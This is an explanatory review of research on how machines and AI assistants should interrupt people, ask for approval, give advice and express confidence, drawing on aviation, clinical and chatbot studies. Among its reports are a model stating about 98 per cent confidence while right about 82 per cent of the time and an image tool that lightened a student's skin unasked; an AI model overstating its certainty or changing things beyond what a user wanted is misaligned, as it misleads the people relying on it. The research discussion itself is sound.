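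When workload was high, the aid diverted low-priority radio messages to a handheld screen as text. High-priority messages still came by radio, after a louder tone than usual. Even after workload fell, the aid kept diverting messages until the wearer had read the waiting texts and pressed a button. Otherwise, the wearer might have heard a new message before reading the earlier ones that explained it.

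Eight men with no military experience tested the aid while walking a circuit outdoors, each playing a platoon leader. They kept running counts of the civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers reported to them, and ordered the right squad forward once all three squads were in position. They also had to solve two arithmetic problems a minute. In the busy trials, they received 8.7 messages a minute instead of 3.8, and the extra ones described the wider situation, such as the location and condition of other teams.

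In those busy trials, the aid made the men significantly more accurate at both counting and directing squads. They also responded to the arithmetic alerts in 3.8 seconds with the aid and 8.6 without it, although this difference was not statistically significant. But after each busy trial the experimenters asked three questions about the wider situation, and the men answered 30 per cent correctly without the aid and none with it. The diverted messages had stayed on the handheld screen, but the men chose not to read them.

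The fall to zero comes from the data of five men, because the experimenters lost the data for the other three. Dorneich and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but an exact test on five people could not reach the usual threshold even if every score fell. The result is still plausible, because people can hardly answer questions about messages they have not read.

It is less clear that the sensors helped. The aid diverted all the messages about the wider situation, in effect removing one of the men's jobs, and that alone could have improved their other work. Comparing the aid with a simple switch that diverted the same messages throughout the trial would show whether measuring workload added anything.

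The experimenters had also decided in advance which messages mattered. In the field, a routine report of where a friendly unit has moved can later stop a commander from firing on it.

### Telling people what is waiting

People can choose a better moment for an interruption if they know what it involves. In *Not Now!*, Ho, Nikolic and colleagues (2004) tested this with 48 students who directed simulated air traffic on a screen. From time to time a flashing red box announced another task, in which students counted the fast pulses in a series of flashes on the screen, beeps in a headset or vibrations on the wrists. Urgent tasks began almost at once, but students could put off the others for up to two minutes.

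One group saw only the flashing box. Another could click to find out how urgent a task was, how long it could wait, and whether they would have to watch, listen or feel. A third group got this information automatically.

Students who had the information put off the visual tasks for an average of 22 seconds, compared with about 15 for the others. This was sensible, because they needed their eyes for the air traffic. The group with automatic information was late in handing over an aircraft to the next controller, or forgot to, 15 times, compared with 22 times for the group that had to click and 38 for the group with no information. All three groups counted pulses about equally well, so the students with automatic information did not handle traffic better by neglecting the counting.

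An alert's sound can also indicate urgency. *Auditory alerts for in-vehicle information systems* (Wiese and Lee, 2004) reports two driving-simulator experiments with 16 people each. The car had voice-operated e-mail and a collision warning, and half of the collision alarms were false.

In the first experiment, drivers released the accelerator about a third of a second sooner when the collision warning was louder and more insistent. They then took a fifth of a second longer to reach the brake, which Wiese and Lee interpret as a more controlled response. Drivers found this warning more annoying and less appropriate than the gentler one, and reported a higher workload with it. In the second experiment, a more insistent rhythm did not make drivers release the accelerator sooner, so the faster release in the first may have come from the extra loudness.

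In both experiments, drivers who found the sounds more annoying reported a higher workload. A difficult drive could have raised both ratings, but the pattern gives designers a reason to save harsh sounds for real danger.

The timing of a trivial alert can matter as much as its sound. When an e-mail alert came 0.3 seconds before the collision warning, drivers released the accelerator 0.24 seconds later than they did without it. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels nearly 7 metres in that time. In the second experiment, the e-mail alert came one second before the warning, and drivers responded 0.27 seconds sooner, perhaps because the sound had made them more alert. A car maker that tested the e-mail system and the collision warning separately would miss both effects.

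### Assistants that speak first

Chatbots usually wait for a question, but designers have begun to build assistants that offer help without being asked, as Microsoft's paper clip did. People sometimes resent such advice even when they believe it. Rudman and Zajicek (2006), in *Autonomous agent as helper*, gave 13 people a choice of two questions about medicinal herbs. As soon as each person started on one, a researcher playing the software mentioned that the other might be quicker. Seven wished they had not received the suggestion, and several explained that they had already committed to their choice. This is a problem for designers because software can usually detect a choice only after the user has begun to act on it.

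Copying the way people interrupt may not help a machine choose its moment. Edwards and colleagues showed 80 people videos in which a synthetic voice interrupted someone playing Tetris. One version of the voice followed habits observed in people. It waited for a quiet moment in the game, spoke faster when the game was urgent, said "hey" or "excuse me" when the game was easy, and phrased its questions casually. The other version read each question as written, at a busier moment. Viewers did not rate the first version's timing as better, and they thought its style was less appropriate and less consistent. However, they were only watching the game, and the casual wording ("Got any pets?") may have put them off regardless of the timing.

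A programming assistant has more information about when to interrupt, since it can see the user's work. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students write small programs with three versions of an assistant built on GPT-4. One version only answered requests. The other two also sent messages and edited the code unasked, and one of these used a moving cursor and a status label to show what it was doing.

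The two proactive versions intervened 398 times. Students used 53 per cent of the interventions, ignored or missed 35 per cent, and found 12 per cent disruptive. They responded most often just after they had pasted in several lines of code (73 per cent) or run the program (67 per cent), both natural breakpoints. But they ignored about half the messages sent when they finished a block of code, many of which merely acknowledged the work and offered more help.

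The assistant also stepped in when a student had done nothing for 30 seconds, on the theory that idle people have attention to spare. Students said they were often thinking hard at those moments, so a mediator that relies on counting keystrokes can interrupt at the worst time.

On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated disruption at 1.6 with the assistant that answered only when asked, 4.6 with the proactive one, and 3.8 with the proactive one that showed its activity. The last two ratings did not differ significantly. Students took about 19 seconds to make sense of each contribution from the proactive versions, compared with 35 seconds for the assistant that answered only when asked, but they did not finish their programs significantly sooner with the proactive versions.

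*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit. Sixty-five students each programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants. Their code passed about 12 to 18 per cent more tests with the proactive assistants, but the ordinary chatbot could not see the students' code, so some of the gain may have come from better-informed help.

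Two of the assistants waited at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions, and 80 and 90 per cent of the students who used them preferred them to the ordinary chatbot. The third waited only 5 seconds and offered five suggestions at a time instead of three. Only 47 per cent preferred it to the chatbot, though it raised test results by about 12 per cent, as much as one of the other two did. Test results alone would not have shown how much the third assistant annoyed people.

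Chen and colleagues' assistants also offered help to idle users, after only five seconds, yet most students liked two of the assistants. The results may differ from Pu's because of how the help was offered. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary in a side panel, which students could open if they wanted to, much like McFarlane's negotiated method, whereas Pu's assistant could start changing the code itself. Newer models should make better suggestions than the ones both teams used, but they could still interrupt at bad moments.

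### When should an agent ask?

AI agents now carry out long tasks while their users do something else, and often interrupt them with a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that lacks a piece of information, which it could find in old records or get from a busy manager. In the best policy, the agent uses two thresholds on the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask sooner, presumably because it can do that work while it waits. Asking sooner helps the agent use its time but puts more demands on the manager, who may be supervising several agents.

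Agents ask for two different things, facts and permission. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" in a company with more than one Sarah. The agent needs to know which Sarah and how much, and guessing would mean deciding for the user. Once it has the facts, it may still need permission to make the payment. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of whether models judge such cases correctly, therefore gives them four choices: act, ask permission, request information or refuse. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which tests whether agents remember how their users like to be consulted, also counts the two kinds of question separately. An agent with permission to book meetings without asking may still need to ask what time the next one is.

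An agent that asks permission too rarely may do things its user never wanted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an Asian student who asked an image program to make her portrait look more professional. The program lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A general request for permission to edit the picture would not have helped, because she had already asked for an edit. *Designing for Doubt* recommends that a request for permission name the exact action and what it will change.

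The harm from asking too often is less obvious. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent consult a person whenever its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. It counts sending an e-mail as irreversible, so an agent that sends 40 routine replies a day would ask for approval 40 times. Many users would soon approve the replies without reading them.

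The expected-cost rule shows why that matters. Suppose each request does 1 unit of harm by taking the user's attention, and the user would object to 2 per cent of the agent's actions. Moving a file to the wrong folder does 20 units of harm, so a request prevents 0.4 units on average and is not worth making. Deleting the wrong file does 500 units of harm, so a request prevents 10 units on average and is worth making, provided the user reads it. If trivial requests have taught the user to read only one in 20, the request about deletion prevents only 0.5 units on average and is no longer worth making.

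One compromise is to let an agent act freely where mistakes do little harm. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents, by default, can read files and edit those in the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit a computing job or to edit files elsewhere, since edits there could alter the agents' own permissions. Another compromise, suited to actions the user can easily undo, is to act first and report afterwards. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes this option in a survey about an agent that adds 15-minute study sessions to a calendar.

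When an agent needs approval for something that is not urgent, it can add the request to a list and go on with other work. McFarlane's results support letting the user decide when to open the list, and those of Ho and colleagues support showing what each request is about and how long it can wait. However, neither experiment involved requests for approval. The agent may also run out of other work if the user puts off the requests for too long.

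## Should a machine report what it sees or say what to do?

Once a machine has someone's attention, it can describe the situation with a status display or recommend an action with a command display. For example, an aid that detects ice on an aircraft could show "ice on the wings" and leave the response to the pilot, or it could show "lower the nose".

A command saves the pilot the time of working out how to respond to a diagnosis, which is easy to get wrong when the problem is ice. Ice on the wings can make them stall, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Ice on the tail can make the tailplane stall, which pitches the nose down, and the pilot recovers by pulling it up. A pilot who sees "lower the nose" can act at once, but can't tell from the command where the aid has detected ice. If the ice is actually on the tail, following the command makes matters worse. The report "ice on the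 wings" would be equally wrong, but the pilot could check it against the feel of the controls.

The two displays also differ in manner. In Brown and Levinson's terms, a command threatens the pilot's wish to act freely, while a status report is like a hint, and a busy pilot may fail to act on it.

### Early experiments

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury gave people a simulated air-defence task in which they identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group saw only the aid's identification of each aircraft, another saw only its recommendation on whether to engage, and a third saw both. Participants knew that the aid might make mistakes, but not when. When the aid was right, all three groups did better than people without an aid, and none had a clear advantage over the others. When it was wrong, the group that saw only identifications did better than both groups that saw recommendations,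 including the group that also saw identifications.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested the same contrast on 27 commercial pilots, as part of a project to build an aid for flying in ice. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment. The pilots, in three groups of nine, flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that shook the aircraft and controls as ice would. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight, and nowhere in four. One group had no aid, another had a status display showing where the ice was, and the third had a command display showing what to do about it. The information was right 70 per cent of the time.

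In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), pilots without an aid stalled 30 per cent of the time. Those with an aid stalled 18 per cent of the time when its information was accurate and 89 per cent when it was not. These figures combine the status and command displays, but with inaccurate information both aided groups performed worse than the unaided group. Inaccurate information did the most harm when it came as a command or when the pilots were unfamiliar with the kind of icing.

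The stall rates imply that this aid was worse than none. With an aid that was accurate 70 per cent of the time, pilots would stall in about 39 per cent of approaches, compared with 30 per cent unaided. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match flying unaided. The true threshold may be higher, because pilots who encountered fewer errors might trust the aid more and miss a larger share of them.

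The status display probably failed because it showed a diagnosis without the evidence behind it. In a survey of 386 airline pilots for the same project, 93 per cent said they mainly detected ice by looking for it. Pilots cannot see the tail from the cockpit, so a pilot whose display wrongly showed the ice on the wings had no easy way to discover the error.

In 2007 Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman varied both the reliability of an automated aid and the form of its advice. Eighteen people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy, in a task much like the battlefield version of Guyton's experiment. The aid listed the possible pairs in no useful order, ranked them all, showed the best three, or showed only the best one. It was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

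Correct advice made decisions faster. When the aid was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more with the three kinds of recommendation than with the unranked list. A likely reason is that people with a fairly reliable recommendation stop checking the distances themselves, whereas people with an unranked list have to compare the options every time. When the aid was right only 60 per cent of the time, its errors also led to worse decisions by people who used the unranked list.

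### When a command is worth the risk

Whether a command or a status display is better depends on a combination of how often the aid is right, whether the person has time to think, and how often they would catch an error.

Suppose that a pilot who sees a command always has time to follow it. If the command is wrong, the pilot catches the error and does the right thing 10 per cent of the time. A pilot who sees a status display needs longer, and has enough time in 95 per cent of emergencies. Given that time, the pilot acts correctly whenever the display is right, and catches half of its errors. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, the chances of a good outcome are:

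command = 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.82

status = 0.95 × [0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5)] = 0.855

The status display wins narrowly. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Good outcomes with a command | Good outcomes with a status display |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 82% | 85.5% |
| Enough time to think in only 70% of emergencies | 82% | 63% |
| Aid right 95% of the time | 95.5% | 92.6% |
| Pilots catch 40% of wrong commands | 88% | 85.5% |

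Time pressure matters most here. With the less reliable aid, the status display is better only if pilots have time to use it in at least 91 per cent of emergencies. In the last row, the command is better because the pilot can check it, perhaps against an instrument beside it.

The table treats all failures as equally bad. If doing the wrong thing causes three times as much harm as acting too late, the status display is slightly better with the aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, even though it leads to more failures. Pilots with a command do the wrong thing in 4.5 per cent of emergencies, for an average harm of 0.135, counting a late action as 1. Pilots with a status display act too late in 5 per cent and do the wrong thing in about 2.4 per cent, for an average harm of 0.121.

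Sarter and Schroeder recommend status displays in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues instead suggest commands for urgent problems such as a stall, and status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the crew has time to decide. That advice does not settle the icing case, because a stall near the ground is urgent and the wrong response can be fatal. A designer would have to estimate the numbers in the example or make the aid more reliable before installing it.

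### Collisions and diversions

The case for commands is strongest in collision avoidance, where the crew may have less than half a minute to avoid another aircraft and may be unable to see it in cloud or darkness. NASA slides use this example to show how much an aid can do, from displaying all nearby aircraft, to picking out the greatest threat, to offering a choice such as "climb or turn left", to ordering the crew to climb. Airliners carry a system that gives such orders.

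The crews of both aircraft also have to make compatible choices. If each crew saw only the other's position, both might decide to climb. The systems on the two aircraft therefore exchange signals, so that they order one crew to climb and the other to descend. A better status display would not solve this problem, because each crew needs to know what the other will do.

Coordinated commands to two aircraft work only if both crews obey. In July 2002 an airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. Their warning systems told the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend, but the airliner's crew followed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Questioning a command may protect a crew from a faulty aid, but when commands are coordinated it also makes the other crew's correct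 response dangerous.

The case for status information is stronger when a flight cannot land as planned and the crew must choose another airport. The crew often has minutes, several airports are acceptable, and the pilots may have information that the aid lacks, such as how ill a passenger is. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), 32 professional pilots handled diversions with an AI aid that recommended airports, one that supported their thinking continuously, or a combination. Continuous support helped the pilots think beyond the limits of the system, though this support could be disrupted. They decided faster when it was combined with recommendations, so a designer need not always choose between the two.

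### What happens when later stages fail

When a machine goes from reporting status to giving commands, it moves from the second stage of automation, analysis, to the third, recommending a decision. Researchers conducted a meta-analysis of 18 experiments to find out how performance changes as automation takes on more of the work. Because many of the studies did not report effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions in each study and used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how consistently more automation went with better or worse results.

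More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51) and worse performance after it failed (−0.34). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation also went with poorer situation awareness (−0.29) and, less clearly, with lower workload (−0.24). In the six studies where the added automation moved from analysis to recommending or taking action, the performance figures were more extreme, at +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure.

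The last figure is weaker evidence against commands than it looks, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure in the way the meta-analysis required, and one research group ran both. "Failure" there meant that the automation stopped working and people had to do the task by hand. Crocoll and Coury's experiment and the icing study did not contribute to the figure, because their aids kept working and gave wrong information. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that people lose touch with a task when a machine makes the decisions than it is of how they respond to a bad command.

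Most of the participants were students, and experts may respond differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find the effect among expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation and its measures made it a poor test. But the pilots in the icing study were also experts, and wrong information clearly hurt their performance, so expertise alone does not protect people from a bad aid.

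### Advice from language models

AI systems that help with diagnosis or fact-checking usually recommend an answer and then explain why. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) contrasts this with "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending one, and the person decides. For a mark on a patient's skin, it might set out the evidence for and against melanoma, another skin cancer and a precancerous patch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another approach, cognitive forcing, in which people must give their own answer before they see the machine's recommendation.

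People may ignore a recommendation if the evidence is easy to read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) first asked a few people to judge whether claims were true, giving them a language model's verdict and two relevant documents. The participants often read the documents and ignored the verdict. To make the verdict matter, the researchers limited people to five minutes per claim and instead asked them to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

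In the main experiment, 208 people each assessed eight claims. They said the documents were their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, confident or unsure. They used the documents less when the AI also explained itself, and those who trusted the AI more tended to rely more on its explanations. So an explanation can draw people away from the evidence it is supposed to clarify. However, everyone saw the AI's verdict and could open the documents, so the experiment could not show whether people would have judged better without the verdict.

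They may have used the documents so much because these opened in the same window. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the evidence was behind links to other websites, and people followed any of the links only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

Experts who look at the evidence can still be misled by it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the medical texts it cited. They rated whether each text supported the model's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

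The average conceals a pattern like that in the icing study. The published counts make it possible to separate the decisions in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong:

| Model's answer | Physicians correct before seeing it | Physicians correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |

When the model was wrong, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the model's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Part of that gap may have arisen because wrong answers with plausible sources probably concerned harder cases. Physicians whom the model had already persuaded may also have judged its sources more generously. Still, showing sources did not make wrong advice harmless, even though the physicians had to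 assess every source, which few people would do in ordinary work.

The physicians made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when the model was right, and gave up a correct one 17 times when the model was wrong. The model was right in 87.5 per cent of decisions, so the physicians would have done better by copying it. Answering first may have made some of them reluctant to change their minds, but the study could not test this because every physician answered first.

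*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 clinicians that compared seeing an AI's opinion before giving one's own with seeing it afterwards. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. The paper reports an accuracy of 85 per cent when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent with the usual reference materials. The three-point gap is too small to show that seeing the AI's opinion first is better, but the trial does not support the idea that clinicians do better by answering first.

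Order also matters for the AI if it can see the clinician's answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this input can make the AI's advice either more accurate or more harmful, so a model given the doctor's diagnosis before producing its own may repeat the doctor's mistake. An independent second opinion requires the system to withhold each party's answer from the other until both have committed to one.

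Even a well-designed exchange may add little to what the AI can do alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews the trial by Everett and colleagues and two earlier ones that used GPT-4, and notes that clinicians working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. In one of the earlier trials, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the other, doctors with access made better treatment decisions but took longer.

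The old finding that right advice helps and wrong advice harms therefore still holds with language models. The old preference for status displays is less certain to hold, because none of these clinical trials gave doctors the same evidence with and without a recommendation. As models become more accurate, recommendations compare better with status displays in the worked example, provided that people do not also become worse at catching the remaining errors.

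## How should a machine say that it is unsure, or that it was wrong?

Wrong advice did great harm in the icing experiment, partly because the pilots could not tell a reliable diagnosis from a doubtful one. An aid can display a confidence level for each answer. If an answer is still wrong, the aid can apologise, explain the error, deny it or blame something else.

### What stated confidence should mean

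A machine's stated confidence is calibrated when it matches its accuracy. For example, nine in ten of the diagnoses that an engine aid marks as 90 per cent certain should be correct. But a perfectly calibrated aid can still be of little help.

Suppose three versions of the aid make the same 100 diagnoses. They get 54 of the 60 easy cases right and 24 of the 40 hard ones. They differ only in the confidence they display.

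| Version | Confidence in easy cases | Confidence in hard cases | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0 points | 0.150 |
| B | 78% | 78% | 0 points | 0.172 |
| C | 95% | 80% | 11 points | 0.168 |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. For version C it is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 20) = 11 points. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower Brier score is better.

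Version B has no calibration error, because 78 of its 100 diagnoses are right, but a pilot cannot use its figures to decide which ones to check. Version C overstates its accuracy but gives lower figures for the hard cases. The Brier score accounts for both calibration and the ability to tell hard cases from easy ones, and it rates C slightly better than B.

### Confidence displays for pilots and radar operators

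In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied the icing problem again with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw continual updates of the aid's confidence, including how it had changed over time.

Pilots with the updated display stalled significantly less often, were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The display combined the current figure with its recent history, so it is unclear from this comparison which of the two helped.

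People also take account of how expert a machine is said to be. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then displayed a confidence of 25, 50 or 75 per cent that the image contained a target. These figures were calibrated, so at each level the stated percentage of images did contain one. Some students read that the aid was advanced and had superior test scores, and others read that it was obsolete.

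Describing the aid as an "expert" or a "novice" made no significant difference when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid was 75 per cent confident, students reported a target in 20.3 of 24 images on average with the "expert" aid and 17.8 with the "novice". They also raised more false alarms as the aid's confidence rose, which Spain and Bliss consider a drawback of displaying that confidence.

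That drawback may have been acceptable. Judging by the published averages, students with the "expert" aid reported a target in about 84 per cent of the poor images that contained one and 87 per cent of those that did not, so they could hardly see the targets. Someone who sees nothing does best to answer "target" every time the aid reports 75 per cent confidence that one is present, and will be right 75 per cent of the time. The students were right about 66 per cent of the time with the "expert" aid and 62 per cent with the "novice". Describing the aid as an "expert" moved them closer to the best policy, although a false alarm that led to an attack could do far more harm than a missed target.

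*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009) reports an experiment in which 115 people used an automated aid and trusted it inappropriately when its confidence was low. They seemed to go by rules of thumb instead of working out what the number implied. A 25 per cent chance of a target means a 75 per cent chance that there is none, which is just as useful to know. A display that read "no target, 75 per cent" might make this easier to see.

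### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots can express doubt in words, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer depending on its opening phrase. The figure was 4 per cent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 80 per cent for "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96 per cent for "I am certain it's". The listed figures are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could be largely chance.

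A machine's expression of doubt has less effect when a full answer follows it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the internet. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

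| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4%* | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

*How often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it.

People answered significantly more accurately when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. Impersonal wording produced a smaller gain that was not significant. People without the AI did best, because they used an internet search for 93 per cent of their answers, compared with 19 per cent in the group that saw the AI's answers with no doubt expressed.

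The experimenters added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It helped by making people more cautious in general. Even when a wrong answer came without any expression of doubt, people in the "I'm not sure" group were right 44 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent in the group that never saw any doubt.

General caution helps more when an AI is wrong half the time than when it is usually right. If people behaved as they did in this study, an AI that never expressed doubt would have to be right about 75 per cent of the time to be better than no AI. One that said "I'm not sure" in half its answers would have to be right only about 58 per cent of the time. But in the "I'm not sure" group, doubt about a particular answer raised people's accuracy by about 8 points if the answer was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 if it was right. On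 those figures, adding doubt to every answer does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 70 per cent of the time.

First-person doubt was more effective than the impersonal wording but less popular. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system averaged 2.91 with first-person doubt, 3.36 with the impersonal wording and 3.25 with no doubt expressed.

### What readers infer from an explanation

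A language model can contain information about its accuracy that its prose doesn't convey. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), with 301 people and three models, including GPT-3.5. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants saw only the answer and an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

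For a correct answer and a wrong one picked at random, the models' own confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with only 59 or 60 per cent for participants' estimates. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and accuracy was between 50 and 63 per cent. Participants who expected a chatbot to do better may have been right about the questions people ordinarily ask.

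In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People believed longer explanations more, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A designer who adds detail to help people judge an answer may only make the answer more persuasive.

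When Steyvers and colleagues went back and analysed only the trials in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps were narrower. Participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to correct the model. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can check the answer, ask an expert or put off the decision.

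### Doubt in newer models

Some recent models state their confidence about as well as a person does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better). The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25 per cent confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

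In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average but was right about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy. Because GPT-5.6-sol stated more than 90 per cent confidence in almost all its answers, a user who knew that it was overconfident still could not tell which answers to check.

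More reasoning does not always make a model's confidence better calibrated. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that on logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a calibration error of 34 points before it worked out an answer and 47 points afterwards. Training may work better. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to report its confidence reduced confident errors more than tenfold without making its reasoning less accurate.

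Even accurate confidence figures must be shown in a way that readers can use. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays on 192 people answering medical questions: a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, and shading on individual words. None improved accuracy. Shading the doubtful words made people agree with the AI more often (73 per cent, against 67 per cent with no display), and figures for each step made them less likely to open the sources (32 against 56 per cent). The detail may have given people the impression that the answer had already been checked. However, the figures were often overconfident, so a better-calibrated model might have produced a different result.

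Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* and found that they disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from its source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer. A label such as "about 8 in 10 answers like this are correct" would rule out some of these readings.

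### After a mistake

The same interviewees said they could forgive a wrong answer marked as doubtful, but not one given confidently. One expected to be "very mad" after a confident error, and probably to give up AI. The accompanying experiment, with 5,151 people, did not support this. Confidence and source labels slightly changed what people thought of a chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether its answer was right. But each person judged only one response, and resentment may build up only after several confident errors.

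People lose trust in machines faster than they gain it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory test with an automated aid, and its failures changed their trust more than its successes did. The size of the error matters too. Spain describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant with a pump that sometimes malfunctioned. Their trust fell in proportion to the size of the fault, and it took time to recover after a severe one.

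What a machine says after an error can make matters worse. Nass described a telephone system that misheard callers and blamed them for it. People disliked it more than a system that blamed something else, such as noise on the line, and it was also less effective. Blaming the line avoids threatening callers' positive face. But if the software is at fault, that excuse is false, and callers may waste time looking for a quieter room. The system can say "Sorry, I didn't catch that" to avoid blaming the caller or inventing a cause.

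In 2015 Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested whether apologies and promises could repair trust in a robot that had made a mistake, using a simulated office evacuation with 319 people. Both worked if the robot offered them when it next asked people to trust it, but not if it offered them straight after the mistake. People may have forgotten the earlier apology by the time they had to decide, or not connected it with the new request.

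A machine's attempts to repair trust work less well after repeated failures. In 2023 Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded to them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. Denials worked worst, and the other three worked about equally well. Users may be right to react this way, since a robot that promises to do better and then repeats the mistake gives them reason to discount its next promise.

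### Should a machine try to win trust back?

Most of these experiments count a repair as successful if trust rises, but an apology does not make the machine more reliable. Suppose the engine aid is right 80 per cent of the time and a pilot believes it is right 95 per cent of the time. An error lowers the pilot's estimate to 85 per cent, and an apology restores it to 95. The apology has widened the gap between trust and reliability from 5 points to 15.

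The same apology can help a pilot who overreacts to the error. If the error lowers the pilot's estimate of the aid's reliability from an accurate 80 per cent to 50, an apology that brings it back to 80 improves calibration even though the aid has not changed. Whether a repair helps therefore depends on how much the pilot trusted the aid before the error and how far that trust fell.

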